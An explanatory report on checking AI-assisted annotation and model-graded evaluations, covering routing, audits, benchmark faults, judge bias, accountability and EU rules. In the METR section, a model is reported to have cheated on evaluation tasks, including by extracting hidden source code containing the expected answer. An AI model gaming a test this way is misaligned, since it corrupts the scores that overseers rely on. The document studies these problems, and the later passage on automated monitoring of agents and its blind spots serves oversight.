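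How much work this saved is also uncertain. People dealt with 186 fields, about half the number on the page, but Yi counted fields, not hours. Choosing between two versions of an address may be quicker than typing it out, but a disputed field is probably harder to read than an average one. In one place Yi also describes the same numbers as fields reviewed, and in another as fields corrected.

Yi also applied the method to a larger sample, first reducing it from 210 columns of print to 60, partly by dropping columns on which the models often disagreed. Each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of the 13,595 remaining fields. Before the reduction, one pair had agreed on 80% of the fields and the other on 75%, so transcribing the complete directories would take more human work than one would expect from the final figures.

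### Projected savings

Two other studies report cost savings of more than half, but both figures are projections. In *Towards Integrating ChatGPT into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (2025), a domain expert and 15 other annotators, some human and some automated, classified land use in satellite images. The researchers then simulated a pipeline that sends images with low automatic certainty scores to people. In the simulation, the pipeline cut the total cost by more than 50% with little loss of quality.

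This study used the expert's labels as the standard, which made the expert right by definition, so the hybrid could at best match the expert at a lower price. Whether it can do that still matters to a team that can't afford experts for everything. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the satellite study, also describes a project on carbon emissions in company reports in which non-experts judged the LLM's answers. This substantially reduced the need for experts. A hybrid can therefore save money by using cheaper people as well as by using fewer human labels.

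The evidence for the other projection is weaker. Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, asked three PhD students and three LLMs to rate the emotion in 652 lines from 50 songs, scoring each line for pleasantness and intensity. The researchers then trained routers to predict whether a person or an LLM would label a line better. They estimate that a pipeline sending 26% of lines to people would cut labour costs by 70%.

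Their cost for human labelling looks too high. For about 42,000 lines, at 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour, one label per line would cost A$8,750. They want three labels per line, which would cost A$26,250, but they give a total of A$87,500, enough for ten labels per line. This hardly affects the percentage saving, but sending 26% of the lines to three people would save about A$19,400 before setup costs, rather than the roughly A$65,000 their total implies. They sensibly add 20–25 hours of expert time for setup and estimate that the hybrid isn't worthwhile for fewer than 1,000 lines.

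The projected saving also assumes that the router sends the right lines to people. The four routers chose the better source for 62–67% of test lines, while always choosing the LLM would have been right for 52%. By the researchers' standard, a person was the better source for 44 of the 91 test lines, but the most accurate router identified only 21 of those. One of the listed inputs is how much human annotators disagreed about a line, which a team can know only after paying several people to label it.

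The researchers judged the human and LLM scores against a weighted consensus of those same scores, and counted whoever came closest as the best annotator for that line. The lead researcher checked 100 lines and mostly agreed with the choice (kappa 0.72). But the paper doesn't compare the quality of the finished hybrid labels with that of labels from people alone or models alone, so its claim of better quality remains untested.

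### Model accuracy varies between tasks

A model's performance on one annotation task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken used GPT-4 to repeat 27 annotation tasks from recent social-science articles. The tasks came from 11 password-protected datasets, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers during training. The labels were generally good, but quality varied considerably between tasks, even within one dataset. Adjusting the prompts didn't remove the problem. In numerous cases the model's labels differed significantly from human judgement.

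Models newer than GPT-4 are more accurate on many tasks, but their results still vary. Experts upheld most of the GPT-5 answers they reviewed in the clinical-trial study by Babaeipour and colleagues, but in the tutoring study by Ahtisham and colleagues, the first labels from GPT-5 and two other models agreed poorly with the reference labels. On Yi's test page, the worst of four models from 2025 made three times as many word errors as the best. These studies use different measures, and none repeats the 27 tasks with a newer model, so they can't show whether the variation has narrowed.

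A team therefore needs some human labels of its own before it can tell whether a hybrid is worthwhile.

### What experiments on people and AI show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence against combining people and AI. It analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people, an AI system and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

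Annotation mostly resembles what Vaccaro and colleagues call decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. These made up about 85% of the results and had a slightly worse average, −0.27. The decision tasks include spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs, which are both close to ordinary annotation. In both, people saw the AI's prediction and then made the final choice.

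| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across the experiments, when people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

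At CHI 2024, a conference on human–computer interaction, Wang, Kim and colleagues presented an annotation experiment that shows how advice can help or harm. Megagon Labs' *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* summarises the work. An LLM labelled texts and explained its choices. A verifier then used 150 features of the texts, labels and explanations to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. It found errors better than a method based on the LLM's own probabilities.

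People then relabelled texts with no help, with the LLM's label, or with its label and explanation. When deciding how two sentences were logically related, people were most accurate with both the label and the explanation. When deciding what stance a text took, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. When the LLM was right, more help made people more accurate. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference.

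This is a particular problem when a team combines routing with assisted review, because routing selects the items the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose people label 85% of conversations correctly without help. When they see the model's label, they get 92% right if the label is right and 55% if it is wrong. Across the whole collection, where the model is right 96% of the time, seeing the label would raise their accuracy to about 90%. Among the 10,000 doubtful conversations, where the model is right only 75% of the time, it would lower their accuracy to about 83%. The figures for people are invented, but they illustrate why a team may want people to label the doubtful items without seeing the model's label.

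### Why routing differs from joint decisions

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Routing instead divides the items between people and the model. If s is the share of items that go to people:

hybrid accuracy = (1 − s) × model's accuracy on the items it keeps + s × people's accuracy on the items they label

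A hybrid is more accurate than the model alone if people do better than the model on the items sent to them, and more accurate than people alone if the model does better than people on the items it labels. People therefore don't have to be better than the model overall. Suppose the AI in the hotel-review experiment was right on only half of the 25% of reviews it was least sure about, and people were right on 55% of them. Sending just those reviews to people would give an accuracy of 74%, slightly above the AI's 73% and well above the 69% that people reached with its advice.

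The argument is sound but doesn't guarantee a gain. If people are right on only 45% of the doubtful reviews, routing lowers the accuracy to 72%. The meta-analysis provides little direct evidence, since only three of its experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. The experiments also predate most current models.

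People and models can also label items independently and then combine their answers. If two people are each wrong on 5% of items, the model is wrong on 4%, and all the errors are unrelated, a majority vote of the three is wrong on only 0.6%. That is about as good as the vote of three human auditors described earlier, so the model could replace one of them. He et al. cite a study in which combining crowdworkers' labels with GPT-4's was more accurate than using either alone. *From Conversation to Automation* (2025) cites studies from 2021 and 2024 in which people and LLMs together outperformed either alone. These results are compatible with the meta-analysis, which reports an average. But the majority vote needs two human labels for every item, so it saves much less work than routing.

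### The separate effects of routing, review and audits

Most of the studies above test routing and review together. Yi's results come closest to separating them, because they give the error rate after each stage of review. But the extra stages required more human work, so the comparison doesn't show how best to spend a fixed budget.

None of these studies compares the same pipeline with and without an audit. Yi's larger project included an audit, in which a person checked one field from each of the 60 columns, chosen at random from those on which the models had agreed. The person found no errors, so the audit did not change the dataset. It also provided only limited information about the error rate. Finding no errors in 60 checks gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.9%, but Yi expected a rate below 0.4%. Confirming that would take about 750 checks without an error.

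An audit improves labels only if someone acts on it. In the running example, correcting every error found in a random audit of 1,000 conversations would lower the error rate only from 4.12% to 4.08%. A large improvement requires a wider repair, such as relabelling a whole batch. That improvement is due to both the audit and the repair, since the team might never have started the repair without the audit.

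People find an average of 250 errors per 1,000 labels among the 10,000 doubtful conversations, compared with 18 per 1,000 in a random sample of the rest. As long as the data and the model stay the same, a team will usually correct more errors by spending its whole budget on routing. A short comparison of accuracy at equal cost would therefore tend to make audits look wasteful, but they become valuable when something goes wrong among the labels that nobody would otherwise check.

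A fair test of audits would have to run long enough for that to happen. Researchers could run two copies of a pipeline for several weeks, each with its own team and the same total human hours. One team would spend all its time on doubtful items, while the other would reserve some time for random audits and follow a fixed rule for repairs. The researchers would introduce a faulty prompt or a new subject without warning, then score both sets of labels against independent reference labels.

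The table summarises the evidence.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megagon Labs, on Wang, Kim and colleagues | Relations between sentences; stance | People with no help, with the LLM's label, or with the label and explanation | Help raised accuracy on one of two tasks; wrong labels made people less accurate | Compares forms of review, not complete pipelines |
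| Sahitaj and colleagues | Propaganda techniques in tweets | People before and after seeing model suggestions | Measured time fell by 73%; agreement rose | Different tweets and annotators; no independent reference labels |
| *Towards Integrating ChatGPT into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* | Land use in satellite images | Human and automated annotators against an expert; simulated routing | Projected cost fell by over 50% with little loss of quality | Nobody ran the pipeline; the expert was right by definition |
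| Yi | Fields in old medical directories | Four single models, then one and two stages of review | Measured word error fell from 4.4–14.1% to 0.3% | One page; no result for people alone; no hours or costs |
| Liyanarachchi and colleagues | Emotion in song lyrics | Human and LLM scores; routers that choose between them | Projected labour cost fell by 70%; routers were right 62–67% of the time | No score for the finished hybrid labels |
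| Pangakis and Wolken | 27 social-science tasks | GPT-4 against human labels and trained classifiers | Generally good labels, but large differences between tasks | Old model; no hybrid |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 experiments, mostly decisions | People, AI and both together | Together better than people, but worse than the better of the two | Almost no experiments that divided the work; studies end in June 2023 |

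## How are model-graded AI evaluations checked by people?

An AI evaluation gives a model tasks and reports how well it did. Open-ended answers have to be graded individually, and developers can give that job to another model, called a judge. The judge applies a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain or avoid, and labels each answer or each requirement as a pass or a fail. Some judges read transcripts, the full record of what a model did, and label events such as cheating. The published score summarises these labels, often as a percentage. A model-graded evaluation is therefore an annotation project with the rubric as its guideline, and the judge's errors carry over into the score.

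Uneven false flags can even put two systems in the wrong order. In the earlier comparison of two chatbot versions, both gave harmful advice equally often, and uneven false flags created a gap between them. If the older version were slightly safer and the judge made as many false flags on each version as before, the older version could still be rated less safe.

| | Older version | Newer version |
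|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful by the reference label | 2,700 (5.4%) | 3,020 (6.0%) |
| Rightly flagged by the judge | 2,266 | 2,534 |
| Wrongly flagged by the judge | 2,400 | 800 |
| Harmful according to the judge | 4,666 (9.3%) | 3,334 (6.7%) |

The judge correctly labels 94% of the older version's conversations and 97% of the newer one's, yet its labels show the newer version as safer by 2.7 points.

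On average, a human audit of 500 conversations from each version would show the older one ahead by 0.6 points, but with the same 2.5-point margin of error as before. It would usually show that the judge was unevenly strict, but not which version is safer. To find out, the team would have to audit about 6,600 conversations from each.

### How PaperBench tested its judge

*PaperBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems can replicate AI research papers. Its rubrics break each replication down into many small requirements, and a model judge decides whether the attempt meets each one. To test judges, the researchers built a separate benchmark, JudgeEval, from partial replications of five papers. They graded every requirement by hand and treated these grades as correct. They compared the grades from five OpenAI models with the human grades and averaged the results across papers. They chose o3-mini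 as the most cost-effective judge, with an F1 score of 0.83 and a cost of $66 per paper.

F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If people would pass 100 requirements, a judge with precision and recall of 0.83 would also pass 100, 17 of them wrongly. A judge with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.93 would have the same F1 but pass 124. With a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.75, F1 would again be 0.83, but the judge would pass only 81. An evaluation that publishes a total score should therefore also publish the judge's average score next to the human average on the same items, preferably for each system it ranks.

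Five papers are also a small sample, however many requirements they contain. If a judge misunderstands one paper, it may get dozens of related requirements wrong, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of papers than on the number of grades. The replications were not a random sample of what the judge would later grade. The researchers created them from scratch or by modifying the original code, and an AI system's attempts may fail in different ways.

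The natural comparison for the judge's 0.83 is the score that a second human grader would get against the first. The judge would be nearly as good as another person if that score were 0.85, but would be making far more mistakes than a person if it were 0.95. Both scores have to come from the same items, because people agree more on easy requirements than on hard ones. The comparison also has to be repeated whenever the judge changes.

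### Tests that reject correct answers

Some evaluations use software tests instead of a judge, but tests can mislabel answers too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and remove the faulty ones, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

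The experts missed many faults. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

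The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and tests that reject correct solutions are an obvious cause of repeated failure. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, so on this evidence alone the faulty share of the full set could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%.

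The upper end is very unlikely, since o3 regularly solved those 362 problems. But a model can pass a faulty test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

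A random audit of 60 of the remaining problems would have helped to estimate how many more were faulty. If it had found no faults, the 95% upper bound would have been about 16 more, and the estimated share for the whole set would have been between 16% and 20%. Even the 82 problems already found faulty affect how the scores should be read. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

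OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

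| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Items audited | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 286 flagged by the filter |
| Found faulty | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Items not audited by people | 362 | 445 |

The second audit improved on the first in two ways. OpenAI reported the faults as a share of the whole benchmark, and the engineers formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. But OpenAI doesn't describe any human check of the 445 unflagged tasks. If 5% of those were broken, the audit would have missed about 22 broken tasks. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% is a judgement that falls between the results of the two reviews, not an estimate from a random sample.

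The missing check also makes the engineers' verdicts harder to interpret. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. That could mean the filter was excellent, or that engineers who received only suspect tasks expected to find something wrong. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were.

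The engineers were also more likely to notice tests that let incomplete solutions pass, choosing this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Unlike overly strict tests, which lower scores, these tests raise them, so an audit that looks mostly at failures can easily miss them. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### Which runs count as cheating?

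When an evaluation has few highly informative tasks, a few labels can decide its result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

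| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They can differ so much because they depend on how the team counts cheating. Suppose a model appears to complete six of ten tasks of a certain length, but cheats on two of the six. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the team leaves those two tasks out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so two labels determine whether the horizon is above or below the length of these tasks. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and at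 the longest lengths there may be no other tasks to use instead.

One problem is whether METR labelled the right runs as cheating. Under its standard method, a missed case of cheating counts as a success and makes the time horizon too long, while a real success wrongly labelled as cheating counts as a failure and makes it too short. METR doesn't say in its post whether people or models labelled the runs, or how anyone checked the labels. A human audit would need to look at runs labelled as cheating and at runs that weren't, including successes. On long tasks, where there are few successes and each one matters, people could check them all.

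The other problem is how to score runs in which the model cheated, which would remain even if every label were right. Counting these runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, counting them as successes assumes it could have, and leaving them out assumes the remaining tasks are representative. Nobody knows whether the model could have done the task honestly, because it didn't try. People have to choose among these assumptions according to what the figure is for. METR published all three results, which was the most useful option. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce the number of doubtful runs.

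### How well supported is Anthropic's 26%?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models lead 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from an index that Anthropic built from internal records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. At level 3, AI collaborates under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

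The line between levels 3 and 4 matters most, because over 90% of the work is at level 3 or above. Suppose Claude leads 20% of the work. If the rating model correctly labels 90% of that work as Claude-led and mislabels 10% of the rest as Claude-led, the index will be 26% (18% plus 8%). The true share could also be much larger if the model tends to underrate Claude's role.

The rise since February is harder to attribute to rating errors. If the model always rated a tenth of other work as level 4 by mistake, the February figure would have been about 10%, not less than 1%. A constant error rate therefore can't account for the increase, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way. But the error rate may have changed, because if much more of the work had reached level 3 by August, a model could have mistaken more of it for level 4. The figures are better evidence of a large rise than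 of a level of exactly 26%.

Human ratings could settle much of this, but neither Mint nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions any comparison with them. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If people rated a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing the model's ratings, their ratings would give the share at level 4 to within about four percentage points. The audit should cover both months so that people can also check the low starting figure.

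Anthropic's staff are not an ideal source of these ratings. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Outside raters with access to the records would be better placed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

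A later METR investigation, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the general picture but doesn't test the index. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The company told METR that this came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously. That fits an index in which most work is still below level 4, but it would fit a figure of 15% or 35% equally well.

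Anthropic uses an automated system to monitor its own AI agents. Mint reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The 50 cases may be the right ones to investigate, but people can't learn from them how many problems the system missed in the transcripts it didn't flag. Even if people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts at random and found no problems, the upper bound on the share with problems would be 0.1%, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 transcripts a week.

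### Why not use a second judge?

Comparing a model judge with a second model is much cheaper than a human audit and finds some mistakes, but it can't show how many mistakes the two judges share. If they give the same pass-or-fail label to 96% of answers, each might be wrong on 2% of answers, with no mistakes in common, or on 10%, including 8% that both get wrong. Telling these cases apart requires reference labels for some of the answers on which the judges agree.

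Model judges may well share many mistakes, as the models at TikTok did. Adding a third judge to break ties doesn't catch these mistakes, because the first two judges agree on the wrong answer.

Judges may also favour certain systems. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on how researchers evaluate language technology. Some found that automatic measures built on a model give higher scores to outputs that resemble that model's own, or score machine-written text above human text. Others found that LLM judges favour longer answers or are influenced by the order of the answers. The latest of these papers date from 2024, so they can't show how strong these biases are in current judges.

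The order effect is easy to fix by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to fix. Using a judge from a different company may remove it, but only if that company's model doesn't prefer similar answers. Evaluators can test for the preference directly by having people blindly grade random answers from each family, then comparing the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores across families. If, relative to the human scores, the judge's scores are three points higher for its own family than for the others, the preference can reverse a ranking, as the uneven false flags did in the chatbot example.

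Dhar and colleagues faced the same problem in their own review. Two LLMs assigned topics to the papers, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then checked all 257 papers by hand for wrong or missing topics, including the papers on which the models had agreed.

### Are people good enough to grade expert work?

A serious objection to relying on people to check model grades is that AI systems now produce work that few people can grade. Even specialists may miss a subtle fault in a proof or a long program. Dhar and colleagues list many known weaknesses of human evaluation, such as unclear criteria, differences in expertise and heavy workloads. Three experts reviewed each problem for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty problems still got through.

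Auditors' mistakes inflate the judge's measured error rate, especially when auditors make more mistakes than the judge. If a judge is wrong on 5% of answers and the auditor makes unrelated mistakes on 10%, the judge would appear to be wrong on 14%.

Weaknesses in human audits are a reason to improve them rather than let models check each other. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by using more engineers and having a second team confirm their findings. People can also use AI tools to gather evidence and still make the decision themselves. OpenAI's agents ran tests and inspected code, which a tired reviewer might skip, and a researcher then decided whether the task was broken. OpenAI argues that models have recently made such faults easier to detect.

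Expert grading is expensive. In the GDPval evaluation, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the solutions, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. A team with less money can have the model judge grade everything and have two experts separately grade a small random sample, then compare their evidence. If the experts still disagree about an answer, the team should rewrite the rubric or report the score under each expert's grade.

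## Who is accountable for a wrong label?

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines an actor as accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences range from a fine to bad publicity. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than responsible or well run.

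By this definition, a team that publishes its error rate is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the figure or can make the team answer for it. Accountability also concerns what has already happened, so asking users for their views before a project starts doesn't count either. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen (2015), who describes accountability as including establishing the facts and assigning causality. That is difficult in a hybrid pipeline because several organisations contribute to each label.

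### One label and five parties

Suppose the model labels the blood-pressure conversation "not harmful", nobody reads it, and the team releases the dataset. Another company trains a chatbot on the conversations labelled "not harmful", and the new chatbot also tells people they can stop taking their tablets. Five parties might have to explain how this happened.

| Party | What it has to explain | Who can ask | Possible consequence |
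|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline author | Why the guideline didn't mention prescribed drugs, or why its wording was unclear | Pipeline operator | Has to rewrite the guideline |
| Model supplier | What it claimed about the model's accuracy, and whether it changed the model without notice | Pipeline operator, as its customer | Loses the contract |
| Pipeline operator | Why it chose this model, this confidence threshold and this size of audit | User of the data, regulator | Has to relabel the data or pay compensation |
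| Auditor | Why she accepted the label, if she saw it | Pipeline operator | Retraining or dismissal |
| User of the data | Why it trained a medical chatbot on labels it hadn't checked | People who received the advice, regulator | Has to withdraw the chatbot |

Of the five, the auditor is the least likely to have influenced a wrong label. If each conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of being audited, auditors will see about nine of the model's 920 misses. No auditor will read the other 911 or so, and only the operator can explain why.

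The model's supplier usually can't explain a single label, since it may never have seen the guideline or the conversation. It makes sense for the operator to answer first for a wrong label, because it chose the model, the threshold and the audit. The operator can then hold the supplier or the guideline author to their agreements. The user of the data has to justify separately what it chose to use the labels for.

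Without such an arrangement, each party can say that another is responsible. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes this happening over working conditions. In April 2026, the outsourcing company Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Meta said that Sama was the employer, Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law, and Kenyan officials were promoting outsourcing as a source of jobs. Arends cites a count of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for this work, so a wrong label may pass through several firms before anyone notices it.

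### The records behind an explanation

Nobody can explain a label months later without records. The table lists the records a team should keep, with invented entries for a case in which the blood-pressure conversation did go to an auditor.

| Record | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline version | Which rule applied at the time? | Version 3, which doesn't mention prescribed drugs |
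| Model and prompt versions | What produced this label, and which other labels did it produce? | Model version of 4 May, prompt 12 |
| Confidence score and threshold | Why did the model's label stand? | Score 0.97, threshold 0.90 |
| Audit probability | How many similar errors does this one represent? | 1 in 100 |
| Blind audit or assisted review | Did the auditor give an independent opinion? | Blind |
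| Original and final labels | Did a person change the label? | "Not harmful", changed to "harmful" |
| Reason for the change | Was the fault in the model, the guideline or an earlier human decision? | Advice to stop a prescribed drug; gap in guideline |
| Action taken | What happened to similar labels? | Guideline revised, 2,000 drug conversations relabelled |

Each missing record makes a particular question impossible to answer. If the team overwrites the model's label with the auditor's, it can no longer calculate the model's error rate. If it loses the audit probability, it can't tell whether the error represents 16 conversations or 184. And if it doesn't keep old versions of the guideline, someone could blame an auditor for breaking a rule that didn't exist when she made her decision.

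A record can also include the evidence for a label. *An LLM-Assisted Toolkit for Inspectable Multimodal Emotion Data Annotation* (Kuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for recordings of people's facial expressions, movements and heart rates in virtual reality. Software finds moments when a signal changes sharply, and GPT-5.2 drafts a description of each one. Each draft links to the relevant part of the original recordings, so an analyst can check it and then edit or discard it. The researchers haven't yet tested whether this saves time or improves the labels. In a chatbot conversation, the equivalent would be a link to the sentence that made the advice harmful.

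### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires suitable management of the data used to train, validate and test these systems, including its annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, which is a good reason to audit subgroups separately. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum audit.

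*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record for other systems. The institute suggests, among other things, giving each version of a dataset a unique identifier, so that developers can find the data behind a faulty model. Article 12 concerns the finished system, so it doesn't clearly oblige a labelling team to keep the records in the table above.

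*Article 14* requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the awareness requirement as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness may not be enough, given how strongly suggestions affected people's labels in the experiments described earlier. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control.

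The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duty under *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under the Act, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the other requirements have been met, and it doesn't replace a good system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the other requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

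None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national enforcement arrangements weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

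Systems already on the market on the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for years without meeting these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Act does provide the forum and the consequences in Bovens's definition. Market surveillance authorities supervise companies, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through these authorities, and member states have to set penalties. But for high-risk systems, the duties that these bodies would enforce will not apply for more than a year.

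### Reporting moderation errors

The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates online platforms. Article 15 requires companies to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 20 gives users a way to complain about moderation decisions, and platforms can't settle these complaints by automated means alone.

An error rate in one of these reports means little unless the platform explains how it measured the rate. Suppose a platform removes everything that the model in the running example flags. It could truthfully report that 96% of the model's decisions are right, or that 40% of its removals are wrong. It could also count as errors only the removals it reversed after a complaint. If one in ten of the 3,200 wrongly removed items leads to a successful complaint, the platform will reverse 320 of its 8,000 removals and report an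 error rate of 4%.

This last method also rewards platforms for making it hard to complain. If the platform's complaints form were so hard to find that only one in twenty of those items led to a successful complaint, its reported error rate would fall to 2%, although the model was no better. A reader comparing two platforms therefore needs to know whether each figure comes from complaints or from a random audit, whether it covers content left online as well as content removed, and who supplied the reference labels.

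### Does a human check keep someone accountable?

The main argument for human checks is that a person can answer for a decision in a way that a model can't. A model can produce a justification when asked, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose. A person can also notice cases that the guideline's author never thought of, and reconsider a decision when a user complains. Bovens adds that accountability is partly preventive, since people who expect to justify their decisions may take more care. All this depends on whether the reviewer can find errors and act on them.

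One objection is that a human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. A hospital might refuse to buy a model that misses 920 harmful conversations, then change its mind when the seller promises that a person will review every label. In the greenhouse-gas experiment described earlier, people caught only 31% of the errors that took applying the rules to detect. At that rate, reviewers would still miss about 635 of the 920 conversations, too many to justify the hospital's change of mind.

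Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has proposed moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. The institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and a democratic body would review and approve it. In a labelling project, this would require the operator to show an acceptable error rate before the labels are used, instead of relying on reviewers to catch errors afterwards.

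The objection applies less to random audits than to routine review. A reviewer who checks each label is part of the system and helps vouch for it, whereas an audit tests the system and can show that it isn't good enough, provided a bad result stops the release.

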